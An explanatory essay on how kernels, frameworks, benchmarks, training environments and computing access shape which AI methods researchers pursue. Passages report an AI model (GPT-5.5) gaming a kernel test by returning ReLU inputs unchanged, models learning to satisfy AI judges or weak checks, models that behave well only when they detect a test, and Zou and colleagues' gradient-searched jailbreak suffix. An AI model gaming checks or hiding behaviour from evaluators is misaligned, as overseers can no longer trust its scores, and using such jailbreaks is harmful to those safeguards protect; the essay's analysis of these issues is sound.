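Here i and j are positions in the window, c is the input feature and o is the output feature. In one version of capsule networks, each input and each weight is a 4 × 4 matrix instead of a number, so every multiplication in the formula becomes a matrix multiplication.

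Barham and Isard tried to run capsule networks at Google, but the existing convolution kernels required single numbers in a fixed arrangement and did not accommodate a capsule's extra dimensions. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argued that designers of accelerator software put their effort into a few large, heavily tuned kernels, and that relying on these inflexible kernels hinders research.

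One option was to write a new kernel by hand. Adrian Colyer wrote in his 2019 summary of the paper that scheduling instructions well on an accelerator is very hard even for a standard convolution, and that capsules make it harder.

Another option was a compiler that writes kernels automatically. Facebook (2018) had released one called Tensor Comprehensions, which generates thousands of candidate programs, times them and keeps the fastest. The company said it could match or beat frameworks with hand-tuned libraries "in favorable cases". Barham and Isard found that such compilers often fell well short of a chip's peak speed. In one test on an ordinary convolution, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. Tensor Comprehensions did better on the capsule calculation, where it beat a hand-written CUDA kernel after about 17 minutes. But a full model contains many kernels,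 and a researcher may change several in an afternoon.

In practice, the easiest and fastest way to implement capsules was with operators that TensorFlow and PyTorch already had. The program had to copy and rearrange the data to fit those operators, and it wrote about a hundred times more data to memory than the calculation needed. This is partly because neighbouring windows overlap. With a 3 × 3 window, most inputs belong to nine windows, so a program that lays out each window separately stores each of those inputs nine times. Further rearrangement adds more copies.

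A good kernel for one step doesn't fix this, because kernels also differ in the order they need numbers stored in memory. The compilers of the time picked a fixed order for expensive steps such as convolution and added a rearrangement wherever two steps used different orders.

Barham and Isard also described a circular problem. They wanted programmers to refer to dimensions by name, such as "height" or "colour", instead of by number. That was hard to try because the kernels required a fixed order of dimensions. Kernel authors had little reason to support anything else, because every framework used fixed orders. Kahn and colleagues wrote their own small framework partly to avoid this kind of problem. It requires only a few basic operators and builds the others from them, so a researcher who wants to change how the framework works has much less code to rewrite.

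The capsule case is good evidence that a software lottery existed. GPUs at the time could run the calculation quickly, but producing the code to do so required either specialist work or a long search. Two years later, *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) still found the calculation "usually very slow" in existing frameworks, and proposed two ways to speed it up by treating it as many small matrix multiplications.

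It is much weaker evidence that software is why capsule networks did not catch on. Capsule networks check whether predictions agree, which takes extra computation no matter how good the kernels are. They also did not match the best ordinary networks on large photo collections such as ImageNet. Better tools might have let researchers close that gap, or the method itself may have been the limit.

### What language researchers say about their tools

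For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers for about an hour each about how their field had changed. They held the interviews between November 2022 and May 2023 and compared the answers with counts of citations and software names in the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's papers.

Interviewees remembered using software from their own research group or writing new code for each project. One said their team used to spend about 90% of its time reimplementing other people's papers. Once papers came with code in TensorFlow or PyTorch, building on them took much less work. Another summed up the effect as "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". In the Anthology, mentions of frameworks were increasingly concentrated on whichever framework led at the time.

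The same thing then happened with models. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Hugging Face made it and similar models easy to download and adapt. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the Anthology cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year. The paper that introduced the Transformer reached 27% in 2021, and the paper on GloVe, an older method, reached 21% in 2019. Not all of the papers that cited BERT used it, since many authors would cite it as background or as a rival. BERT also beat earlier models on many tasks, so convenience can't explain all of its popularity.

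Gururaja and colleagues describe shared software as "implicit funding". Like a grant, a good tool lets a group do work that it would otherwise lack the resources for, but only if the work suits the tool. Some interviewees said that new students used to need six months to get started and now need a few weeks. If a few weeks means three, a project that the tools don't support, and that still takes 26 weeks to start, now takes almost nine times as long to start as a supported one, even though it is no harder than before.

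Interviewees valued these tools highly. They said that students without a computer science background could now build language applications, and that shared code made it easier to reproduce other people's results. They also described drawbacks. One had used a popular evaluation program whose unstated assumption about input format greatly inflated the scores on a well-known dataset. Several mid-career researchers disliked Python but used it because the well-supported tools were written for it.

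The sample is limited because most interviewees worked at North American institutions and all had published at least three papers in language or related fields. It would mostly miss people who gave up because the tools didn't suit their ideas, though a software lottery should affect them most. The interviews are good evidence that researchers consider convenience when they choose methods, but they can't show how much better the neglected methods would have done with equal support.

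### Attention: one fast kernel and many slow variants

The effect of missing code is easier to measure for attention, because engineers have timed many variants of it on the same chips. FlashAttention's speed depends on a mathematical trick. The step that rescales each row of scores, called softmax, replaces each score x with eˣ and divides by the total for the row. To avoid enormous numbers, programs first subtract the row's largest score, m, which seems to require the whole row at once. FlashAttention instead goes through the row in blocks, keeping the largest score so far and a running total d. For each new score x, it corrects the old total:

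new d = old d × e^(old m − new m) + e^(x − new m)

For the scores 1, 3 and 2, d goes from 1 to 1.14 to 1.50, the same total the program would get if it started with all three scores. Dong and colleagues note that general-purpose compilers did not support this trick well, so experts wrote the kernels by hand.

With the older program, a researcher who wanted to penalise distant words could alter the stored table of scores with a line or two of PyTorch. FlashAttention never stores the whole table, so the same change has to be written inside the kernel in CUDA, which is difficult. Variants that FlashAttention didn't support ran as fast as before, but the standard method was now several times faster.

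Experts also have to redo much of the work for each generation of chips. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that the second version of FlashAttention reached 50% to 73% of the A100's theoretical peak, and that the third reached 85% on the newer H100. On the next generation, Blackwell, matrix multiplication became twice as fast, but the circuits that calculate exponentials did not speed up as much. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the fourth version therefore approximates exponentials with polynomials. Attention variants can lose support in these rewrites. When Dong and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, the third version, then still experimental, did not support two variants that the second did.

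| Variant | What it changes | FlashAttention-2 | FlashAttention-3 (2024) | FlexAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Hides later words | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | Uses only nearby words | yes | yes | yes |
| ALiBi | Penalises distant words | yes | no | yes |
| Soft-capping | Limits very large scores | yes | no | yes |
| PrefixLM | Lets the words of an opening passage see one another | no | no | yes |
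| Neighbourhood | Uses nearby pixels in an image | no | no | yes |

Researchers also want to combine variants, but ten variants that they can switch on or off independently give 1,024 combinations, far too many to tune by hand.

FlexAttention, which Dong and colleagues built at Meta, relies on most attention variants changing only one step. The user writes a short function that either changes a score or marks which pairs of word fragments to ignore, and PyTorch's compiler inserts it into a hand-written attention kernel. The tool also divides the table of scores into blocks of 128 × 128 and skips any block whose pairs are all ignored. For a text of 16,384 fragments, each row of the table has 128 blocks. If each fragment is compared only with fragments up to 256 places back, the kernel needs at most three blocks per row.

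For variants that FlashAttention-2 already supported, FlexAttention ran at between 0.68 and 1.43 times its speed, so users sometimes gave up a modest amount of speed for flexibility. FlexAttention could be much faster for designs that combined features, even when older kernels supported each feature separately. For one combination of ALiBi with a memory-saving form of attention, it ran the attention step of text generation 5.37 times faster, because FlashAttention's kernel had no tuned code for that pair. Gains for whole models were smaller, with training up to about 2.4 times faster and text generation up to about twice as fast.

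Some developers adopted attention variants that lacked fast kernels. Dong and colleagues mention that Mistral 7B used a sliding window, Gemma 2 used soft-capping and MPT-7B used ALiBi, all before FlexAttention came out. The companies that built these models could pay engineers to write the missing kernels. A student with the same idea would have had to accept a slow implementation or choose another project.

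### Compilers and AI-written kernels since 2025

FlexAttention only helps if a variant fits its template. Differential attention, which subtracts one attention result from another, does not fit, and neither does a form of attention in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. You et al. extended PyTorch's compiler to apply FlashAttention's technique automatically to ordinary PyTorch code. Their version made AlphaFold's attention at least five times faster than the normal compiler did, but AlphaFold as a whole became only 6% to 9% faster, which suggests that this step accounted for roughly a tenth of its running time. A missing kernel can therefore make one step much slower while barely slowing the whole experiment. They tested the compiler on running finished models but not on training, and its kernels were slower than FlexAttention's for variants that ignore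 many pairs of words.

Standard kernels can also be a poor fit for uses outside language. Some models for tabular data apply attention along both rows and columns. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that FlashAttention-4 is generally slower than Nvidia's cuDNN library for attention down the columns. The study used eight AI coding agents to try to improve the kernel.

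If AI can write good kernels cheaply, the software lottery should matter much less, but early claims should be treated with caution. *CudaForge* (2025) examined the ten largest speed-ups reported for CUDA-L1, an AI system for optimising GPU code, and found that nine used no custom kernel. The largest, a 120-fold speed-up, was on a problem from KernelBench, a popular benchmark of 250 kernel-writing tasks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later excluded that problem because its correct answer is always zero.

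Zhang and colleagues also tested seven AI models in May 2026. One task was to write ReLU, an operator that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were never negative, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned them unchanged, and it scored a 374-fold speed-up. GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch by the benchmark's usual rules, but only 0.88 times as fast when the tests were stricter and PyTorch was allowed to use the chip's matrix circuits. However, the models had to answer without running or revising their code, which is not how people normally use them for this work.

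Agents that can test and revise their code do much better. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports an AI-generated kernel that ran 1.71 times as fast as the expert-written baseline in a contest. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote new attention kernels for Nvidia's two latest generations of chips at the time. These kernels beat FlashAttention-3 in 135 of 182 test cases and FlashAttention-4 in 98 of 124. On average, they were 10% faster than the fastest existing kernel in each case on the older chips and 7% faster on the newer ones. They handle only the forward pass, so training a model would still require a kernel for the gradients.

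That agent was improving standard attention, which already had the best kernels. In *CuBridge*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to adapt kernels to attention variants that FlashAttention did not support. When they asked GPT-5 to adapt an expert kernel directly, its first attempt worked in only 21% of cases. In their system, the model first translates the kernel into a simpler description that a computer can run and check. It then changes the description to match the new variant and edits only the corresponding parts of the original code. This worked on the first attempt in 70% of cases and within five attempts in all of them. The resulting kernels were on average 1.18 times as fast as FlexAttention's on the A100 and 1.62 times on the H100.

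CuBridge needs an expert kernel to start from, so it helps most with ideas that resemble already popular ones. It can help with a new form of attention, but might not with something as unusual as a capsule network. Ma and colleagues add that less common chips often lack expert kernels.

Meta has used AI to write kernels for its own accelerator. PyTorch has hundreds of operators, and a model won't run fully on a new chip until someone has written kernels for all the ones it uses. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a kernel, tests it on the chip and uses the error messages to try again. It produced working kernels for 481 of 568 operators, which together passed more than 20,000 tests, and running it on the whole set takes a few hours. The kernels are designed to be correct on many kinds of input rather than fast.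 A researcher with an unusual model could therefore run it on the new chip much sooner, but might still have to wait for someone to make it fast.

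## How shared datasets and benchmarks direct research

Kernels and frameworks affect how easily researchers can try an idea, and benchmarks affect whether others count the result as a success. Researchers may still abandon a method that runs quickly and trains well if it scores badly on the benchmarks their field has agreed to use.

### The common task method

Most AI benchmarks follow a method that DARPA, the American defence research agency, called the Common Task Framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides such a benchmark into a problem, a dataset with separate training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking. In MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits. Researchers train a program on 60,000 images, then report how many of 10,000 other images it gets right.

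The test images have to be separate because a program could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising the answers. In the strictest version of the method, competitors never see the test data. They hand their program to a referee, who runs it and announces the score.

Researchers often publish a benchmark's test set, so thousands of people can adjust their programs until the score improves. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by statistical standards this practice should not have worked. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked how much harm it had done to ImageNet by collecting new test photographs using the original procedure. The published scores were too high, as accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the programs' ranking stayed mostly the same.

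### Speech recognition and the decline of handwritten rules

Before benchmarks, researchers working on language programs mostly judged one another's work by watching demonstrations. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that the field was small enough that everyone knew each other, and that DARPA gave grants without asking for specific results. Many programs used grammar and pronunciation rules that experts had written by hand.

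*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the change to Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA. In 1985, with a small budget for speech recognition, he proposed a contest in which programs would transcribe previously unseen recordings. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won easily.

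BBN used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the sound produced by a sequence of hidden states, such as the successive parts of each vowel or consonant. Training on recordings sets the probability of moving from one state to another and of each state producing a particular sound. The program then searches for the words most likely to have produced a given recording. More training recordings improve the probabilities, whereas a rule-based system improves only when someone writes better rules.

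The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a program transcribes a 100-word passage with four words wrong, two missing and one added, its error rate is 7%. Getting "the" wrong counts as much as getting "not" wrong, and a program based on a good theory of how people understand speech scores no better unless it makes fewer errors. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". That objection no longer mattered under the new score, because it counted only errors.

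Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and an IBM group had used them for speech since the 1970s. They improved as computers got faster and digital recordings became plentiful. DARPA's contests produced a result that people with opposing theories could accept and brought the winners money, but they didn't make statistical methods work.

Some evidence suggests that the contests also changed who worked on language and how. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland (2012) tracked how authors moved between topics in computational linguistics papers published between 1980 and 2008. They found that government-sponsored evaluations between 1989 and 1994 brought in new researchers and linked the field's early topics to its later probabilistic ones. The timing fits Koch and Peterson's account, although computing also became cheaper in those years.

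### The Penn Treebank

In 1993, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania described the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English. Annotators had labelled each word's part of speech and, for much of the text, marked how the words group into phrases. The treebank became the standard test for parsers, programs that work out the structure of a sentence.

Researchers scored parsers by comparing their phrases with the annotators' phrases. If a parser marks ten phrases, the annotators marked twelve, and nine match, the parser's precision is 90% (nine out of ten) and its recall is 75% (nine out of twelve). In 1995 David Magerman's parser, which learned from the treebank, scored 86% on both measures for sentences of up to 40 words. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said of the first results that "the climb started". Eugene Charniak's parser reached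 about 90% in 2000.

The treebank provided training data for learned parsers, and the scoring rule also favored them. Linguists disagree about how to group words, so a handwritten grammar that followed a different theory from the annotators' would lose points for reasonable answers. A learned parser picks up the annotators' habits from the training data. But the scoring rule can't explain the whole gap between learned and handwritten parsers, because Magerman's parser also beat a handwritten grammar that IBM had developed for computer manuals.

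### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. It used about a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and it made an error if none was right.

The first two winners of the ImageNet challenge used hand-designed formulas to measure edges and textures, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the measurements. Their error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet learned what to measure as well as how to classify it, and its error rate in 2012 was more than ten percentage points lower. By 2014 nearly all the entries used the same general kind of neural network.

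The size of the dataset affected whether hand-designed or learned methods looked better. Earlier image collections often held only thousands of photographs, and a program with so few examples benefits from measurements that a person has worked out. Suppose a hand-designed method gets 60% of images right after training on 10,000 photographs and 70% after a million, while a learned method gets 45% and 85%. In this invented example, a field that tests only on the small collection could reject the method that does better on the large one.

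Machine learning papers used to show more often how methods differed in the amount of data they needed. Koch and Peterson describe the learning curve, a once-popular graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to develop methods that needed little data. Tables that report only final accuracy have largely replaced it.

ImageNet also helped deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, when it was unpopular. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around it. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not accept it. That is one participant's opinion, but hidden Markov models had overcome experts' contempt in much the same way.

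### How concentrated the use of datasets became

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how evenly researchers use datasets. They grouped papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research, by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one.

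The median coefficient in 2020 was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if 100 uses were divided 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the five-dataset example, that is roughly the change from a division of 46, 25, 14, 10 and 5 to the one above. The estimated change was smaller in language processing, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended on how they set up the statistical model.

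Researchers often used datasets made for other tasks, even though many had been made for their own. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet about 58% of dataset uses in papers involved datasets made for another. That share was about 72% in computer vision and 27% in language processing. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their programs on datasets designed for that purpose.

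Twelve institutions, mainly Western universities and companies, introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded dataset uses. A paper that used three datasets counts three times in that total, so the share of papers that depended on these institutions may be different. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets were funded entirely by companies, the American military or the Chinese government.

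Some concentration is useful, since researchers can't compare methods unless they test them on the same data. Large datasets are also expensive to make, and some need medical records or other material that few institutions hold. Koch and colleagues suggest that the institutions behind popular datasets can shape the field's agenda, but they say proving this was beyond their study's scope.

AI companies now often highlight different benchmarks when they announce new models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they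 analysed.

These results show companies gaining influence over what counts as progress. Of the people who wrote the highlighted benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% were industry researchers and 33.0% were academics. Thirty-six benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to test its own models. The results don't show that the earlier concentration reversed, because companies choose flattering scores for announcements, while academic authors have to satisfy reviewers.

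A benchmark can stay popular after researchers question its quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Of all the times developers highlighted the benchmark in 2025, more than 60% came after the report.

### Environments for learning by trial and error

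Researchers test how well a program plays a game by using an environment, which is another program that accepts an action, works out its effect and returns an observation and usually a reward. A fixed list of questions can't test this, because each move changes what happens next. In reinforcement learning, training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. A shared environment serves the same purpose as a shared dataset and scoring rule.

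The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues described in 2013, let programs play more than 50 games for the Atari 2600 console. A program received the pixels on the screen and chose joystick movements to raise the score. Two years later, Google DeepMind reported results on 49 of the games from a neural network trained on each for 50 million frames, about 38 days of play. The network did extremely well at Breakout, where points come quickly, but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before getting any points.

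Simulated games made it easy to collect enormous amounts of practice, so methods that needed that much looked promising. They were much less attractive for physical robots, which can't practise for 38 days without wear and supervision. The game console also had no source of randomness, so a program could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. In 2018 researchers added an option that replaces the program's chosen move with its previous one a quarter of the time.

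OpenAI released Gym in 2016 to give many environments the same interface. A researcher could write a learning program once and try it on games, simulated robots or balancing problems with very small code changes. This made it easy to work on any problem that someone had already expressed as actions and numerical rewards. If a problem had no obvious reward, someone would first have to invent one. The nonprofit Farama Foundation has maintained Gym's successor, Gymnasium, since 2022.

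AI companies now use environments to train language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An environment might contain a copy of a software project, a description of a bug and a set of tests. The model reads the files, edits them and runs programs, and it gets a reward if the tests pass. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model with automatic checks on mathematical answers and short programs. It had done little such training on software engineering because the checks took too long, and R1 was little better at that work than the model it was based on. In December 2025 the company reported that it had generated more than 1,800 environments for a later model, V3.2.

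Training may involve hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the cost of checking each one matters a great deal. If, for illustration, an automatic test costs one cent and an expert charges $20 per attempt, checking 100,000 attempts costs $1,000 with the test and $2 million with the expert. Such a gap favours mathematics, programming and tasks in which a computer can inspect the final state of a database or spreadsheet. It disfavours work whose quality takes judgement or time to assess, such as choosing a good research question. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but the model in training may then learn to earn high scores from the judge instead of doing better work.

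Automatic checks have a similar problem. A program can pass a weak test without solving the task. The GPU kernel that skipped its calculation, for example, passed because the test never included a negative number. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI interviewed people who build and buy environments. The interviewees named this kind of cheating as one of their main concerns and described growing demand for environments that imitate office work.

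Many of these environments are private. AI laboratories build some and buy others from start-ups such as Mechanize or data companies such as Surge AI. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Prime Intellect opened a public collection in August 2025, but researchers outside the large laboratories generally can't see the environments used to train the leading models. These private environments may influence the models' abilities more than public benchmarks do, since the models learn directly from them.

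Public benchmarks show a similar move towards agents. Baack and colleagues found that developers highlighted tests of agents more often as 2025 went on, and mathematics and coding tests less often. All 12 benchmarks they classed as strategic planning were published that year.

### Faster progress and different progress

The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that a field advances quickly when its researchers share data, share code that others can rerun, and compete on a common score. He credits these practices with much of AI's speed. A researcher can repeat another group's experiment within minutes, change one part and see whether the score improves. Progress slows if any of the three practices is missing. Competitors for the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a common score, but most did not share code,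 so they could not easily build on one another's work.

Donoho points out that contests had brought steady improvement in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech before deep learning became dominant. The linguist Mark Liberman summarised that experience by saying that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit. For example, an error rate that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year reaches about 7% after ten years. This long record is good evidence that the common task method helps with many kinds of technique. It is harder to say how much of AI's recent rapid progress comes from the method, because the field also gained far more money and computing power.

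Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks sped up AI research but argue that they also narrowed it. They interviewed 45 people and searched about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for five approaches to machine learning. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the yearly number of papers on the other approaches stayed about the same, so those approaches made up a shrinking share of the field.

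Their explanation is that a researcher who needs a record score to get published will usually adjust the best existing method. A new approach may need years of work before it is competitive, and the score doesn't reflect a clearer explanation or a lower need for data. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) similarly complains that reviewers treat large models and elaborate experiments as signs of serious work. He argues for changing the culture but doesn't measure how often reviewers reject good small studies.

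Benchmarks alone can't have caused the narrowing, because they were common from the late 1980s and several families of methods led at different times over the next 25 years or so. Koch and Peterson say that this variety ended when one family proved much better at using GPUs and very large datasets. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their argument, adds that large neural networks are hard to understand, so researchers have little except benchmark scores to judge them by.

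Donoho's account of 2012 implies an even stronger effect on direction. He says researchers have since found a more explainable and much cheaper design that could have matched AlexNet's improvement. If someone had entered it that year, he suggests, it might have attracted the investment that went to neural networks. If so, one contest result decided where billions of dollars went. But a design that matches AlexNet in hindsight might not have kept improving as neural networks did, and Koch and Peterson think the alternatives of the time could not have used the new chips and data as well. The question remains untested because no rival has received the same money and a decade of work.

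The historical cases give firmer evidence that benchmarks changed which methods researchers took seriously. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees were glad that measurement had moved the field away from methods that were admired for their "elegance" but performed badly. Others regretted the loss of funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, and blamed it for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. AlexNet closely resembled a much smaller network from 1989, but benchmarks had helped to push neural networks aside while they lacked enough data and fast chips. Funders who went by the scores had no way to tell that the approach would work once these were available.

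## How access to computing power limits who can study what

In 2012 a university group could afford the two gaming GPUs that trained AlexNet. Today's leading language models also run on standard chips, but training one takes thousands of them. Even when a method suits existing machines, a researcher may be unable to use it because they can't pay for enough machines or don't have permission to examine the models that companies have trained.

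A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment of training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text, like the larger of the Llama 3 models that Meta released in April 2024, needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, training takes 4.4 million chip-hours and costs $13 million at the price Karpathy paid. It takes 18 days with 10,000 H100s and 125 years with four. A kernel that doubled the speed would cut those times to 9 days and about 62 years, so a group with four chips still couldn't train the model.

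### The divide between companies and universities

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to measure how the rise of deep learning changed who takes part in AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated AlexNet's win as a shock that affected AI conferences but mostly not the others. They used trends at the other conferences to estimate how many AI papers each kind of institution would have published without the shock. Large technology firms published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than this estimate, and the world's 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

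This is stronger evidence than a simple trend, but it can't separate the effect of computing power from the other advantages firms had in deep learning, such as private data and the ability to outbid universities for staff. The evidence for computing power itself comes from the words used in papers, which showed that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. The estimate is also reliable only if the shock didn't affect the other conferences. If researchers left those conferences to work on AI, the estimated gains are too high.

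*What should be done about the growing influence of industry* (Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson, Brookings) reports that companies, alone or with universities, had the best result on 26% of 20 benchmarks in 2013 and on 90% in 2022. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. The clearest sign of a shortage comes from Canada, where academic demand for GPUs on the national computing platform rose 25-fold after 2013 and the platform could meet only about 20% of it.

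The gap between academia and industry is widest for large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. Epoch AI compiles that list by hand, and its criteria, such as setting a record, probably favour well-funded developers.

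Companies also own most of the computing power in AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that their share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Academics can still rent company machines through cloud services, if they can pay and accept the provider's rules.

### What researchers do with a few GPUs

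Most AI papers don't involve training a leading model. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The papers were about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. The median paper used four GPUs. Only work on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more, and it made up 13.3% of the papers.

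The true median may be higher, because only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, 65 authors said they had used more than the paper stated. Some had not counted experiments that were cut from the final version.

Language research shows a similar pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that the median set-up in 2025 could perform 1,248 trillion operations per second, as many as four A100 GPUs. Between 2020 and 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability but received 27% to 32% of the citations.

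Researchers can do influential work with modest equipment, but their equipment can still affect what they study. People with four GPUs mostly choose questions they can answer with four GPUs, and a survey of published papers misses the projects they never started. The same study found larger set-ups in work on AI agents, programming and language modelling than in work on syntax or sentiment analysis.

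Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics wrote a smaller share of the papers on topics that rely heavily on computing. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers. When the frequency of these terms in a topic rose by 10%, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. Some academics may have been priced out, but the share would also fall if companies joined a topic and no academics left.

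### What each level of access allows

Many academics study models that companies have already trained. After Google released BERT's weights, papers on BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, were the most used in foundation-model papers.

Which safety questions a researcher can study depends on the kind of access they have.

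| Access | Safety research it permits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model | Planting a known flaw and checking whether a test finds it | Results may not hold for large models |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Inspecting its internal calculations, or testing whether retraining removes its safeguards | Developers often withhold the training data and code |
| Using a company's interface | Testing answers for bias, errors or dangerous advice | The weights are hidden, and the company can change or withdraw the model |
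| Working inside the company or under a special agreement | Testing unreleased versions, or following a flaw through training | The company chooses who gets access and may restrict what they publish |

Hardware limits what people can do even with open weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. Retraining all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, which needs at least 14 such GPUs. A group with four can therefore run the model and examine its internal calculations but can't fully retrain it. Training only a small set of added weights takes less memory, which partly solves this problem, and remote tools let researchers inspect models too large for their own machines.

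Research on open-weight models can reveal problems in closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a way to make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. Their program adds a string of text to the request, uses gradients to estimate which changes to the string would make the model more likely to comply, tests the most promising changes and repeats. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, so they ran the search on open-weight models. They then tried the finished strings on ChatGPT and other closed models through their interfaces, and some worked.

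Not all safety research can get around hidden weights this way. Stanford HAI reports that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through a programming interface, the most common form of release, and that developers withheld the training code for 80. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any test based on its answers, and outsiders who can't see its internal calculations have few ways to discover this.

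Company employees often have the best access but less freedom to publish. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 81% of purely academic teams released their code. Using a statistical model, they estimated a rate of about 49% for teams entirely from industry. They recommend "structured access", in which companies let outside researchers study a model under agreed limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and Meta with OPT-175B.

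### Public and charitable computing programmes

Governments and charities have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers computing power. In January 2023 an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That is less than a third of the $1.5 billion that Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, according to Brookings.

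Congress had not provided that money when the National Science Foundation began a smaller pilot in January 2024, using government supercomputers and donations from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The first call for proposals asked for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In May 2024 the pilot gave computing time to its first 35 projects, including work on deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. It has since supported several hundred projects.

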